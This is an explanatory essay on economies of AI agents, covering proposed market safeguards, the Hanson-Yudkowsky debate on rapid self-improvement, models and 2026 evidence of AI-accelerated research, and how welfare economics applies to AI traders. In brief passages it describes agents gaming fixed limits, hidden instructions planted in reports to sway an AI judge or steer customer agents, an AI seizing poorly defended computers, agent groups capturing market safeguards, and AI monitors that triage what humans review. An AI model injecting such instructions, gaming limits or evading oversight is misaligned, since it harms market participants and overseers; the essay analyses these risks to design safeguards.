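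They also suggest making an attack more harmful to the AI systems that launch it, for example with an emergency system that could cripple the production of advanced AI chips. Losing those chips might hurt AI systems much more than it would hurt people. This might work, but people would then be relying on deterrence as well as law.

### Planned and unplanned markets

Tomašev and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, would rely on rules without giving AI agents legal independence. Every agent would belong to a person or company, and the markets where agents trade would have built-in safeguards. *Virtual Agent Economies* classifies these markets by whether someone planned them and by how permeable they are to the human economy.

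| | Mostly separate from the human economy | Closely linked to the human economy |
|---|---|---|
| Planned | A sealed market for testing agents | A supervised market that manages a university's electricity |
| Unplanned | Agents that deal mainly with one another because trading with people is awkward | Agents that buy and sell wherever people do |

The bottom right-hand cell is the default outcome, and the paper proposes planning markets that are partly insulated from the human economy to try to avoid it. A completely insulated market would be useful only for experiments, because agents couldn't buy what people sell or deliver what people want.

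A separate currency for agents would partly protect people from trouble in the agents' markets. If agents bid up the price of computing in that currency and the price then collapsed, people's bank accounts would not be directly affected. But the trouble could still reach people who depend on what the agents do. For example, a hospital whose agents bought computing in the same market could be left without any.

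A company that keeps its agents inside a restricted market loses business to companies whose agents can trade anywhere. Tomašev and colleagues therefore describe permeability as a collective-action problem, in which everyone might prefer more insulation but no company has a reason to insulate its agents first.

Their main warning is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged within minutes and recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. US regulators traced it to a program selling a large number of stock-index futures, contracts whose value follows the share market. The program set its pace by trading volume, regardless of price. Fast trading programs bought the contracts and traded them rapidly among themselves, which raised the volume, so the first program sold even faster. Other researchers have disputed how much of the fall this explains.

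This could happen even if every program followed its owner's instructions. The danger came from how the programs reacted to one another, so testing each one separately could easily have missed it. An automatic safeguard stopped trading in the futures for five seconds, and prices began to recover soon afterwards.

Exchanges later cancelled many of the trades made at absurd prices. In a permeable agent economy, some mistakes would be much harder to reverse. For example, nobody can cancel a delivery of medicine that went to the wrong city last week.

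### Rules for a market of AI agents

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev et al.) turns these concerns into a list of market rules. The safeguards are meant to still work if general capability emerges from a network of agents, so most of the rules apply to what agents do to each other and to the outside world.

The first barrier is a set of controlled gateways. Agents would receive outside information through approved channels instead of browsing the web freely. A person would check payments, messages and code before they could affect anything outside the market. This would block some instructions hidden in outside information and some harmful actions by the agents.

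But people can't check everything. Suppose 10,000 agents each take ten such actions a day, and each check takes two minutes. Checking them all would take more than 3,300 hours a day, or about 417 people working eight-hour days. *Virtual Agent Economies* suggests a hierarchy in which AI monitors flag suspicious activity, automated systems can freeze accounts, and only the hardest cases go to human experts. If 1% of the actions reached people, four or five reviewers could check them. The safety of the market would then depend on how well the AI monitors chose which actions people reviewed.

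Each agent, including those created by other agents, would also need a permanent cryptographic identity linked to its owner's verified legal identity. Without this identity, an agent with a bad record could come back under a new name, and its victims would have nobody to sue. Most of the other rules therefore depend on identity, though it doesn't show which agent in a long chain caused the harm. Tomašev and colleagues suggest borrowing from company law, which can hold a firm responsible without first deciding which employee was to blame.

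Before accepting a risky job, an agent would pay a deposit. If an independent AI overseer found that the agent had acted maliciously or negligently, the deposit would go to the victim or into an insurance fund. To deter cheating, the deposit must be larger than the gain from cheating divided by the chance of losing the deposit. If an owner could gain $500 and the overseer catches one cheat in five, the deposit must be more than $2,500. If the overseer catches four in five, the deposit only has to be more than $625. Poor detection therefore makes the market expensive for honest owners too, and may shut out those who can't afford the deposit.

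Circuit breakers would slow or stop trading when something looked wrong, such as a sudden jump in the number of transactions or one group of agents taking most of the computing power. The response could range from higher fees or speed limits for a few agents to a pause in all non-essential activity. In the 2010 flash crash, a five-second trading pause was enough to interrupt the selling. But a pause can also cause harm if the agents are running something that can't wait, so somebody has to decide in advance which activity is essential.

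Agents could learn to stay just below a fixed limit, so Tomašev and colleagues want some of the triggers to be secret and to change over time, as in a financial audit. This would make the limits harder to evade, but it would give up an advantage of law, that people can know the rules before they act. An honest owner whose agents set off a secret trigger would need a way to find out why and appeal.

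### A fee on redundant data

Some harm comes from ordinary behaviour that no rule forbids. For such cases, economists often recommend a *Pigouvian tax*, a charge equal to the harm an action does to others. Tomašev and colleagues illustrate it with a database that many agents search. If one agent fills the database with near-duplicates, everybody else's searches become slower and less accurate. They propose a fee on new entries that rises with their similarity to verified entries already there.

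Suppose adding a batch of summaries to a database is worth $3 to an agent's owner and costs the owner $1. If the batch is completely redundant, it also costs other users $5. Without a fee, the agent would still add it because its owner gains $2. To discourage this, the database could charge $5 multiplied by the redundant share of the batch.

| Redundant share of the batch | Fee | Owner's gain after the fee | Does the agent add it? |
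|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | $4.75 | −$2.75 | No |
| 40% | $2.00 | $0 | Makes no difference |
| 10% | $0.50 | $1.50 | Yes |

The fee can be set without knowing what the summaries are worth to the owner. An owner who valued the 95% redundant batch at $10 would still pay the fee and add it. That would be the right result, since the benefit would be larger than the harm, but a ban on redundant data would prevent it.

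The harm is difficult to measure. Two independent reports of the same event may look almost identical, yet the second is valuable because it confirms the first. The paper acknowledges that redundancy is sometimes useful and that the fee would have to suit the particular database. False reports are a worse problem. An invented event resembles nothing already in the database, so a fee based only on similarity would make lies cheaper to add than confirmations. The proposal therefore reserves low fees for information that is both new and verifiable, which means that somebody has to pay for verification.

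A similar idea is a tiny tax on every interaction between agents. At a tenth of a cent per message, a negotiation of 20 messages would cost 2 cents, while an agent that sent 10 million messages to wear others down would owe $10,000. But the tax would also discourage useful trades worth less than the tax on negotiating them, including some that cheap AI agents might make possible for the first time. Tomašev and colleagues note that such taxes have risks and downsides.

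### Why safe agents might lose customers

An agent that checks its work uses more computing and takes longer, so it may cost more than a careless one. Suppose a careless agent charges $1.00 for a job and has a 1% chance of causing $50 of damage to a third party. A careful agent charges $1.20 and has a 0.1% chance of causing the same damage. With the expected damage included, the careless agent costs $1.50 and the careful one $1.25. But customers who don't pay for the damage will choose the careless agent and save 20 cents.

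If each owner has to insure against the damage at a fair price, the careless agent's price rises to $1.50 and the careful one's to $1.25. Customers then have a reason to choose the careful agent even if they don't care about the third party. Requiring insurance also helps when an owner couldn't pay for the damage afterwards.

This works only if the insurer can tell the careful agent from the careless one. If it charges both the same premium, the careless agent remains 20 cents cheaper. Tomašev and colleagues want safety certificates that buyers would pay extra for, but they admit that the costs and risks of complex tasks are often hard to estimate in advance. Insurers have even less evidence about a catastrophe that has never happened, and no insurer could pay for one that destroyed most of the economy.

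A market could instead require safeguards from every agent, so that nobody gained by leaving them out. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* proposes this for its agent economy. For each job, one branch would set the rules, another would do the work and a third would judge the result. An agent that broke the rules could lose a deposit in NETX, a digital token. The working paper comes from the NetX Foundation, which develops the system and so has an interest in the design. Compulsory safeguards would raise costs for everyone in the market, and owners might move their agents to markets that don't require them.

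### Who judges the judges?

A *smart contract* is a program that carries out an agreement automatically, for instance by releasing a payment when a file arrives. It can check that the file has arrived, but if the file contains legal advice, it can't check whether the advice is good. Tomašev and colleagues propose having an AI judge read the work and pass or fail it, and the smart contract would then act on that verdict.

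Even an accurate judge can punish many honest agents if cheating is rare. Suppose 1% of 10,000 jobs are fraudulent, and the judge makes the wrong decision 2% of the time, whether or not a job is honest. It catches 98 of the 100 frauds but also fails 198 honest jobs, so about two-thirds of the agents that lose their deposits have done nothing wrong. If humans reviewed every failed job, they would have 296 to check instead of 10,000, which is manageable. At a hundred times the volume, the reviews would again take a large staff.

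Dishonest agents will also try to influence the judge. A report could contain a hidden instruction to approve it, like the restaurant descriptions that told customer agents which restaurant to choose. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want independent organisations to provide the judges and test them strictly. The judge should also use a different underlying model from the worker, since two agents built on the same model may miss the same errors.

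Somebody also has to run the registry of identities, hold the deposits and control the circuit breakers. They could shut a competitor out of the market or ignore a friend's offences. Powerful people, or a powerful group of agents, might take control of these central functions and use the safeguards against others. Spreading control among several organisations would make such a takeover harder, but would also make it harder to stop everything quickly in an emergency.

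### Existing rules and proposals

Since 2000, the US E-Sign Act has recognised contracts formed by "electronic agents", as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person bound by the contract. An AI agent can therefore make a binding purchase for its user, but the user is the party to the contract. Salib and Goldstein instead want the AI itself to be able to make contracts and keep the proceeds.

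| Kind of rule | Already in use | Proposed for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | Software can form a contract for a person or company | AI systems make contracts for themselves |
| Property | People and companies own AI systems | AI systems own money and computing power |
| Identity | Cryptographic identifiers for software and accounts | An identity linked to a legal owner as a condition of trading |
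| Deposits | Some blockchains take deposits from operators who break their rules | AI overseers take deposits from malicious or negligent agents |
| Circuit breakers | Stock and futures exchanges pause trading | Agent markets slow or stop suspicious activity |
| Charges for harm | Many governments tax pollution | Databases charge agents for redundant entries |

The working examples show that the mechanisms are possible, but most of these examples depend on things that are easy to measure. An exchange can measure how far a price has fallen, and a blockchain can prove that an operator signed two contradictory records. Judging whether an AI agent was negligent is closer to the work of a court. Tomašev and colleagues say that many of their proposed measures need further development before they can be used.

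*Virtual Agent Economies* suggests three trials: managing a university's electricity, running a city's delivery vehicles and sharing water among farms. The water trial would probably teach the most about rules between independent parties. A university can order the agents for its own buildings to report honestly, while each farmer would gain by having an agent exaggerate how much water the crops need.

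## Growth: self-improvement as reinvestment across an economy

Rules for AI markets take years to design and test, so it matters how quickly AI improves in the meantime. In one account of rapid progress, a single system rewrites itself, gets better at doing so and soon surpasses the rest of the world. In another, many research services improve tools that all of them use, much as an economy invests part of its output in better machines. How fast AI improves is a separate question from who gets the gains, so either process could be fast or slow, though people often assume that the first would be fast and the second slow.

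### The 2008 debate

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts in which Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this in 2008. ("Foom" stands for an AI system improving its own abilities very quickly.)

Hanson started from tools that help to make other tools. This mutual improvement contributes to growth all the time, but a burst of it usually runs out quickly. By his count, only three such bursts in human history had a large and lasting effect on world economic growth. He then imagined a company, UberTool, that plans to improve a set of tools in private until its costs are low enough to take over most industries, and asked what would persuade an investor that it had even a tiny chance.

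The closest real case Hanson knew was that of Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build better computer tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But these tools had not made the team radically productive, even at improving tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson attributed this lack of radical productivity to the thousands of small insights that useful tools need, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

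Competitors' products also stay closer in quality when progress comes from many small insights. Suppose a product's quality doubles if its maker gets one crucial choice right, and each of two firms has an even chance of doing so. Half the time, one firm's product ends up twice as good as the other's. If the same doubling depends on a thousand independent choices, each improving quality by about 0.07%, the two products will typically differ by only about 1%.

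Hanson's other main argument was that information leaks. Farming and industry spread partly because people could copy what worked, so the first farmers and manufacturers did not end up owning everything.

Yudkowsky agreed that these factors mattered, but he put most weight on what he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes its input. A computer mouse saves a programmer some time but doesn't improve the programmer's brain, whereas an AI system that improves its own design improves the system doing the designing. He thought this difference explained why human brains enabled humans to take over the world, while Engelbart's tools did not enable him to do so. Chimpanzees could not acquire human brains by watching humans, so the advantage did not spread to them.

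He also pointed out that some gains are exclusive. Many people can use the same good design, but an AI system that seized poorly defended computers on the internet could then defend them against other AI systems.

Hanson's case has a gap, because even if progress needs thousands of small insights, they don't have to come from many companies. A company running a million AI researchers would have its own large community of tool builders, like the huge automated firms that Hadfield and Koh describe. Yudkowsky's case also has a weakness, because high recursivity makes a leader faster but doesn't stop its discoveries from reaching competitors who can also run AI researchers.

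### Research as a collection of services

Drexler expects AI to improve recursively without any agent rewriting itself. AI research consists of tasks such as choosing data, designing networks and testing the results, and developers can automate these one at a time with specialised tools. The research produces better tools, which speed up the next round. As people do less of the work, the process approaches full recursion. Drexler calls this process "asymptotically recursive improvement" and regards it as the most direct path to an intelligence explosion.

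For example, one service might write training code, another select data, and a third check for errors. A better error-checker catches more mistakes in the other two services, and in the next version of the error-checker. The collection becomes better at improving AI, even though no program has modified itself.

Drexler also argues that any technique that would let an agent improve itself would help with ordinary research too, and could speed that up first. By the time self-modifying agents were easy to build, the world would already have superintelligent services, and such agents would add little. This is a good reason to doubt that a self-modifying agent would suddenly appear in a world with much weaker AI, but it doesn't rule out one company owning all of those services.

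Drexler thinks people can supervise this process without slowing it much, because they can guide and monitor research without taking part in every step. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, treats supervision as something that could be lost. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he writes that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight", because researchers are still uncertain about alignment. Drexler's arrangement depends on good monitoring, and monitors who see only a summary of ten thousand experiments may miss an important one.

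### When reinvestment becomes explosive

A simple model from the economics of innovation separates speed from ownership. Let A be the level of technology and R the amount of research effort. Technology improves at the rate

dA/dt = k · R^λ · A^φ,

where k is a constant. The exponent λ is the return to effort. It is below 1 if researchers get in each other's way or duplicate work. The exponent φ describes how existing technology affects further progress. It is higher when old discoveries make new ones easier, and lower when the easy ideas have already gone.

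With a fixed number of human researchers, technology grows by a smaller percentage each year whenever φ is below 1. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that φ is usually below 1. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady growth has required more and more research.

Now suppose AI does all the research, and R rises in proportion to A. Substituting A for R gives

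dA/dt = k′ · A^(λ + φ),

where k′ is another constant. If λ is 0.6, then λ + φ is 0.8 when φ is 0.2, 1 when φ is 0.4, and 1.2 when φ is 0.6. The table shows what happens if the first doubling of technology takes a year in each case.

| λ + φ | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | Time for all ten doublings | Value of a six-month lead after ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 13.8 months | 42 months | 20.2 years | 1.1 times the follower's level |
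| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years | 1.4 times |
| 1.2 | 10.4 months | 3.4 months | 5.8 years | 3.2 times |

At 0.8, technology keeps improving but its proportional growth slows. At 1, growth is exponential. At 1.2, each doubling is faster than the last, and the equation reaches infinity after 7.7 years. Real technology can't improve infinitely, so some other limit, such as the supply of chips, would have to slow growth first. But technology could improve a thousandfold well before it reached that limit.

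Fully automating research is therefore not enough to cause an explosion. In the first row, machines able to design better machines do all the research and progress still slows, whereas the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that such a machine would "unquestionably" cause an explosion.

The equation applies whether A describes one program or tools shared by a thousand companies. A distributed process can therefore grow as explosively as a single self-improving mind, and would give governments just as little time to react. The lack of a central agent in Drexler's picture does not rule this out. Ruling it out requires a separate reason to think that λ + φ is at most 1.

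Sharing does affect the starting speed. If ten equal laboratories pool their discoveries and duplicate no more work than the formula assumes, then with λ = 0.6 they progress together about four times as fast as one alone. A laboratory that cut itself off, as UberTool planned to, would lose about three-quarters of its initial speed, which expresses Hanson's argument mathematically.

The last column of the table supports Yudkowsky. It compares the leader with a second laboratory that follows exactly the same path six months behind and learns nothing from the leader. At first the leader's technology is about 1.4 times as good in every case, but under explosive growth the same six-month lead becomes a much larger advantage. Secrets are therefore worth more when progress is accelerating, and leaks matter more.

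The weakest assumption is that research effort keeps up with technology. Experiments need chips as well as ideas, and better software doesn't produce more chips. If R rises only with the square root of A, the exponent in the last row falls from 1.2 to 0.9, and growth slows instead of exploding.

Cunningham and colleagues show that chips can be part of the loop too. Better AI earns money, which buys the chips and data used to produce still better AI. This reinvestment can work through a whole economy or through one company's revenue, but it is slower than improving software because somebody has to build the factories and power stations.

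### How strong the loop was in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues estimated how close AI research was to the threshold, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. They calculated that progress would accelerate by itself if each extra point raised effective research effort by about 15%. After models had gained about 16 points, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive, a compounded gain of 9% per point. This is below the threshold, and the true figure is probably lower because the engineers probably overestimated the benefit. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the researchers expect the effect per point to be rising.

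Their estimate left out the ability to choose good experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this ability on eight AI research tasks. A model proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent did the programming. Each attempt could use one H100, a chip for AI work, for up to 40 hours. The study compared 20 models with the best attempt on each task from a group of 24 human experts.

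Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, so on average it needed less than half the chip time to reach the same result. The efficiency of the leading models had doubled every 14 months until December 2025, and every three months since. But the quality of their final results, after the full 40 hours, doubled every 14.6 months both before and after that date.

They also mostly tuned and combined known methods. Among 540 final submissions, the researchers found none with a component that was new to the literature. The human experts didn't invent anything either, which weakens this as evidence against AI researchers. A bigger problem for forecasting is that the tasks came with a clear score. When the researchers hid the score on four tasks, the efficiency of the two Claude models they tested roughly halved, though the size of the drop is uncertain with so few tasks.

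Jaffe and Sherburn added their trend to the model by Cunningham and colleagues. If AI directed all the experiments and companies spent nothing on human researchers, progress would sustain itself across most of the range of plausible assumptions. If a third of spending still went to human researchers, progress would sustain itself only under the more favourable assumptions, and not under any of them once experiments took more than about 30% of spending. They call these results "naive extrapolations, not forecasts". λ + φ could still be above or below 1.

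Direct evidence from inside a laboratory points to a moderate acceleration. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic and estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI.

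The essay *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that a 1.6-fold increase in engineering speed speeds up overall progress only 1.15- to 1.2-fold. The overall gain is smaller because research also depends on other work and on chips for experiments.

One part of AI development can also improve much faster than the rest. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports METR's estimate that OpenAI's models' text prediction had improved four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as in previous years. This measures the first stage of training, and the models' overall abilities did not accelerate as much. Cunningham and colleagues describe how such a "growth spurt" can end once the steps that haven't improved account for most of the computing.

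### Who gets the gains

Discoveries seem to spread between laboratories. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), noticed that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length, and that Anthropic's doubled in late 2025. nostalgebraist suggests that both speedups came from large-scale training in reasoning, which Anthropic adopted later. If AI assistance had caused Anthropic's speedup instead, its similarity to OpenAI's would be a coincidence. nostalgebraist's explanation would weaken METR's, but it fits Hanson's picture of a leader whose methods leak. Even so, a lead of about a year is long if technology is doubling every few months.

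Training costs also seem low enough for more companies to compete. Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and attributed most recent gains in capability to better algorithms. If an H100 does 400 trillion useful operations a second and costs $2.50 an hour, 10²⁶ operations cost about $170 million. Many companies and governments could pay that. backslashN (2026) worries in *backslashN's Shortform* that this makes the spread of advanced AI harder to slow, because proposed international agreements depend on monitoring large amounts of computing.

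But a company first has to work out what to train. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into final training runs and the rest into experiments. At that ratio, a model with a $170 million training run would need another $1.5 billion of experiments. A competitor who learned the resulting method could skip most of those experiments. So it is unsurprising that Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and that laboratories guard their methods.

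AI laboratories withhold some research evidence that could help their competitors. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers". Laboratories also keep whole models to themselves for a time. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), points out that Kaplan's charts include three unreleased models from August, September and November. The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released.

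Some discoveries favour large companies even after everyone knows about them. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) imagines a method that makes small training runs 1.1 times as efficient and very large ones four times as efficient. A university that tried it on a few chips might conclude it was hardly worth using. Davidson thinks this scale-dependence would be only a small obstacle to a software intelligence explosion, but it would still concentrate the benefits in large companies.

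Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, spread the gains most widely. In late 2026, the best ones were some months behind the leaders. Jaffe and Sherburn left three Chinese open-weight models, Kimi K2.5, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3, out of their trend because they were not at the frontier when they came out. If efficiency doubles every 14 months, a model six months behind has about three-quarters of the leader's efficiency. If it doubles every three months, the same model has a quarter. Open-weight developers could therefore stay six months behind and still lose ground in research ability.

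Outsiders can also share in the gains by renting AI systems. An attempt by Opus 5.5 at a TasteVal task cost $282 on average, including chip time, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. A small company can therefore buy research help that no one could have bought a year earlier. Rival laboratories may buy it too. *My picture of the present in AI* speculates that most people at Google DeepMind may be using Anthropic's models under a deal involving computing power. Trade between competitors is typical of an economy, and Hanson listed it among the things that keep a winner from pulling too far ahead.

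The spread of methods and the sale of research help look like an economy, but the unpublished experiments, unreleased models and huge computing budgets look more like a few large firms with private advantages. The laboratories do not yet resemble UberTool, because they sell much of what they make and pay for more research with the revenue and large sums from investors.

That could change as the opportunity cost of selling access rises. Suppose an hour on a group of chips earns a laboratory $500 from customers, but would be worth $300 if the laboratory's own AI researchers used it. The laboratory should sell the hour. If better models raise the value of the research to $800, it should keep the hour, and may stop offering its best model to outsiders. An early sign would be a falling share of chips serving customers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside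 frontier labs* proposes making three things public, including how computing is allocated.

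## How AI systems differ from human traders

Economists developed their theories of trade by studying people, who take about twenty years to raise and cannot be copied. Miller and Drexler recognised in 1988 that these theories would fit software imperfectly. In *Markets and Computation* and *Comparative Ecology*, they listed the main differences between programs and people, and they expected most of these differences to make markets work better among programs.

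### The 1988 list

| Claim about software in 1988 | Does it hold for AI models in 2026? |
|---|---|
| An owner can expand a specialised workforce almost instantly by copying | Yes, if there are enough chips to run the copies |
| Programs do not suffer when they go broke or lose their jobs | Unknown for the most advanced models |
| Rules can make theft and force impossible | Largely, for access to files and money, but deception remains possible |
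| Using processors, memory and networks harms no bystanders | Only inside the computer, since generating its electricity can cause pollution |
| Successful programs own what they earn | No, the money goes to the people and companies that own them |
| Programs sell only information | No, agents also buy and sell physical goods |

The second claim was safe when the programs did little more than schedule a processor, but it is less safe now. *Post-AGI Economies*, a June 2026 paper on welfare economics, points to research on possible signs of consciousness in machines and treats the moral status of advanced AI as an open question. If going broke could be bad for a program, then markets that improve by bankrupting their worst traders, such as the Hayek machine, would cause harm that nobody counts.

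The third claim is right about some rules and wrong about others. In the design that Miller and Drexler favoured, a program could get access to another program in only three ways: its creator could give it access, a program that already had access could pass it on, or it could create the other program itself. A program without access to an account can't take money from it, whereas a human thief can take the money and risk punishment. Miller and Drexler stressed that this security depends on what a program is unable to do, and that adding a layer of software on top can't remove an ability that exists underneath.

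An instruction in a prompt is one of those layers. An agent that has a company's bank password can use it even if it is instructed not to, whereas an agent without the password would have to find a flaw in the bank's software or persuade another agent to share the password.

Agents can also still be deceived because they can be persuaded. A spending limit of $50 stops an agent from paying $60, but a seller can still talk it into paying $50 for something worthless. Miller and Drexler accepted that no simple rule could prevent fraud, because the rule would have to cover every language in which programs make promises, and in 1988 nearly every program had its own language. Language models have eased that particular problem, because agents now make promises in ordinary language that an AI judge can read.

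Miller and Drexler had high hopes for programs that own their earnings. In a human economy, they noted, a good business method makes money for the people who use it and spreads only if other people notice and imitate it. A successful program could instead buy more processing time and copy itself. The agents in Economy of Minds come close to this, but a commercial model doesn't, because its developer receives the income and decides how many copies to run.

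### The first welfare theorem

Economists' best-known general argument for markets is the first fundamental theorem of welfare economics. Under certain assumptions, a competitive market in equilibrium is *Pareto efficient*, which means that nobody can gain without somebody else losing. The outcome may still be very unfair, since an economy in which one person owns almost everything can be Pareto efficient.

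To prove this, suppose some other arrangement would make Ana better off and nobody worse off. Ana couldn't have afforded her new bundle of goods at market prices, or she would have bought it already. Nobody else's new bundle can cost less than their old one, or they could have bought it and spent the difference on something more. The new arrangement must therefore cost more in total than the old one. But firms that maximise profit already produce the most valuable output they can at those prices, so the economy can't supply the new arrangement.

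This reasoning works only if Ana knows what she is buying and her wants stay fixed. Everything she wants must have a price, other people's choices must not harm her directly, and no buyer or seller can be large enough to influence prices.

AI agents could bring some markets closer to these conditions, partly by making prices easier to compare, as *An Economy of AI Agents* notes. They could also run markets that people would find too fiddly. Miller and Drexler imagined programs buying the right to a certain amount of processor time before a deadline, as a baker might buy next summer's wheat in advance. But some events would still have no price, because contracts have gaps. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) gives the example of a contract for peas that doesn't specify what happens if the peas are rotten.

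### Preferences that a developer can edit

Suppose Ben would pay up to $100 for a city bike and $60 for a racing bike. The developer of his shopping agent earns a commission on racing bikes, so it retrains the agent to value them at $120. The agent then buys a racing bike for $90, which leaves Ben $30 better off by the agent's valuation but $30 worse off by his own. In a market full of such agents, the theorem could hold for the agents' preferences while the market fails the people they shop for.

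If AI systems themselves counted as traders, editing their preferences would make the theorem almost trivial. A developer could train every system to want exactly what it already had, and then any distribution of goods among them would be Pareto efficient.

Advertisers already change people's tastes, and an April 2026 paper, *Post-AGI Economies* (2026), which has the same main title as the June one, agrees that delegation, manipulation and poor information are familiar causes of market failure. But it argues that the theorem's unstated assumptions matter much more once delegates are cheap and companies can engineer preferences directly. It also shows that the ordinary theorem still applies if every AI system is merely a tool and the other assumptions hold. A system that chooses on someone's behalf, such as Ben's shopping agent, does not count as merely a tool.

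An AI agent's bias can distort prices as well as harm the buyer who uses it. Copies of one agent tend to make the same mistakes, so if many buyers use copies that share a bias towards a certain marketplace, the price will reflect that bias. *An Economy of AI Agents* raises this as a threat to what Hayek thought prices did best, which was to combine information scattered among many people.

### Costs that fall with scale

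In the theorem, competition pushes the price down to the cost of supplying one more unit. This is a problem for a product that costs a lot to create and little to copy. Suppose a company spends $100 million training a model, and each job then uses $1 of computing. The average cost per job is $11 if the model does 10 million jobs, $2 if it does 100 million and $1.10 if it does a billion. It never falls to $1, so a company that charges $1 never recovers the cost of training.

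To see what the company might charge instead, suppose customers would buy 100 million jobs at $1 each, and 20 million fewer for every dollar added to the price.

| Price per job | Jobs sold | Income after computing costs | Profit after training costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | 100 million | $0 | −$100 million |
| $2.38 | 72 million | $100 million | $0 |
| $3.50 | 50 million | $125 million | $25 million |

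The company makes the most money at $3.50. At that price, customers go without 50 million jobs that are worth more to them than the $1 of computing each would take, a total loss of $62.5 million. A second company can't solve the problem by training a similar model, because the two would have at most $125 million between them to cover $200 million in training costs.

If a million customers each paid a $100 membership fee and then $1 per job, the company could recover its training costs without discouraging any worthwhile job. This works only if access is worth at least $100 to each of them, and a company with no competitors would be tempted to charge more.

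*How Econ 101 makes us blinder on trade, morals, jobs with AI*, an essay by an economics teacher, criticises introductory courses for hiding this problem. They assume that each extra unit costs a firm more than the last, which keeps firms small and numerous. The criticism is fair to introductory courses, but economists have long studied railways and water companies, whose costs behave much like those of an AI model. The real AI market is also far larger than the one in the example, so it can support several competing models. But it still has only a few large sellers, each with some control over its prices, and the theorem doesn't cover such markets.

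### Trade that outruns review

Good information becomes harder to maintain when agents can produce work faster than anyone can check it. Suppose an honest market report is worth $10 to a buyer and costs $4 to produce, while a fabricated one is worthless and costs 10 cents. Buyers can't tell them apart. If half the reports are honest, a buyer will pay up to $5, which covers an honest seller's costs. Once fewer than 40% are honest, buyers will pay less than $4, and the honest sellers leave. George Akerlof described this kind of collapse in 1970, using the market for used cars.

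Cheap AI makes the market more likely to collapse because one dishonest seller can flood it overnight. It can also help with checking, so the outcome for a given kind of work depends on whether flooding the market or checking the work gets cheaper faster.

Speed also lets an honest mistake do more damage. If an agent makes one trade a second and its owner reviews the account once a day, a single wrong belief can affect 86,400 trades before anybody notices, whereas a human trader with the same belief might have made twenty.

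### What a copied worker earns

In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson works out what happens to wages when workers can copy themselves. The workers, called ems, are computer simulations of particular human brains. In io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson explained that an em's wage must fall to the sum of three costs: renting and running its hardware, training an em for the job (divided by the number of trained copies), and whatever extra it takes to get a second em to compete with the first.

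Suppose the hardware for each copy of an AI lawyer costs $2 an hour, training the lawyer costs $1 million, and each copy works for 5,000 hours. Leaving aside other costs, a single copy would have to charge $202 an hour to break even. With a thousand copies, the price falls to $2.20 an hour, and with a hundred thousand it is barely above $2.

Talented workers would then earn barely more than others. In passages from the book that Bryan Caplan quoted on Econlib in 2016, Hanson predicted that employers would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors than today, because lawyers would no longer be much more expensive. He assumed that enough ems are willing to copy themselves and that they haven't organised to avoid competing with each other.

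An AI developer doesn't need a model's consent to copy it, so the first assumption is easier to meet for AI models than for ems. The assumption of competition is harder to meet. Only the developer of a closed model can sell copies of it, so it can charge well above the running cost until a rival offers something similar. Anyone with enough chips can sell the work of an open-weight model, so the price of that work should come closest to Hanson's prediction, but the developer then has to pay for the training in some other way.

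Hanson also pointed out that an em that works for eight hours and then ends needs a third of the hardware of one that rests for the other sixteen. He expected most ems to live such short lives. Companies already use AI agents this way, starting a copy for a job and ending it when the job is done.

AI labour can be expensive even though AI systems can be copied. Copying pushes the price towards the running cost, which includes rent on the chips, and that rent will be high if people have many valuable uses for the chips.

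### Byrnes's four complaints

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks economics courses leave people badly prepared to think about future AI. His essay *Four ways learning Econ makes people dumber re: future AI* (2025) is about AGI, by which he means AI that can do what ambitious adults do, including founding companies and learning to operate unfamiliar robots. He wrote that no such system existed yet.

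He first objects to the words "labour" and "capital". Economists are used to capital, such as a loom, that makes workers more productive and cannot start a rival business. AGI would also be manufactured, but it would find new work for itself as people do. Economists who classify it as capital may therefore expect it to behave like a loom.

A commenter called jmh replied that Byrnes should look at human capital, economists' term for the skills that workers carry with them. Applying the term to skill that can spread to a million bodies in an afternoon extends it a long way. Growiec (2025), in *The Hardware-Software Framework*, proposes replacing the old division with one between physical work and information processing, whether a person or a machine does them. *How Econ 101 makes us blinder* makes the same point more simply by saying that earlier machines extended the human brain, while AGI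 would replace it. The essay adds that even those earlier machines might have impoverished workers if people had wanted only more wheat instead of an endless variety of new things.

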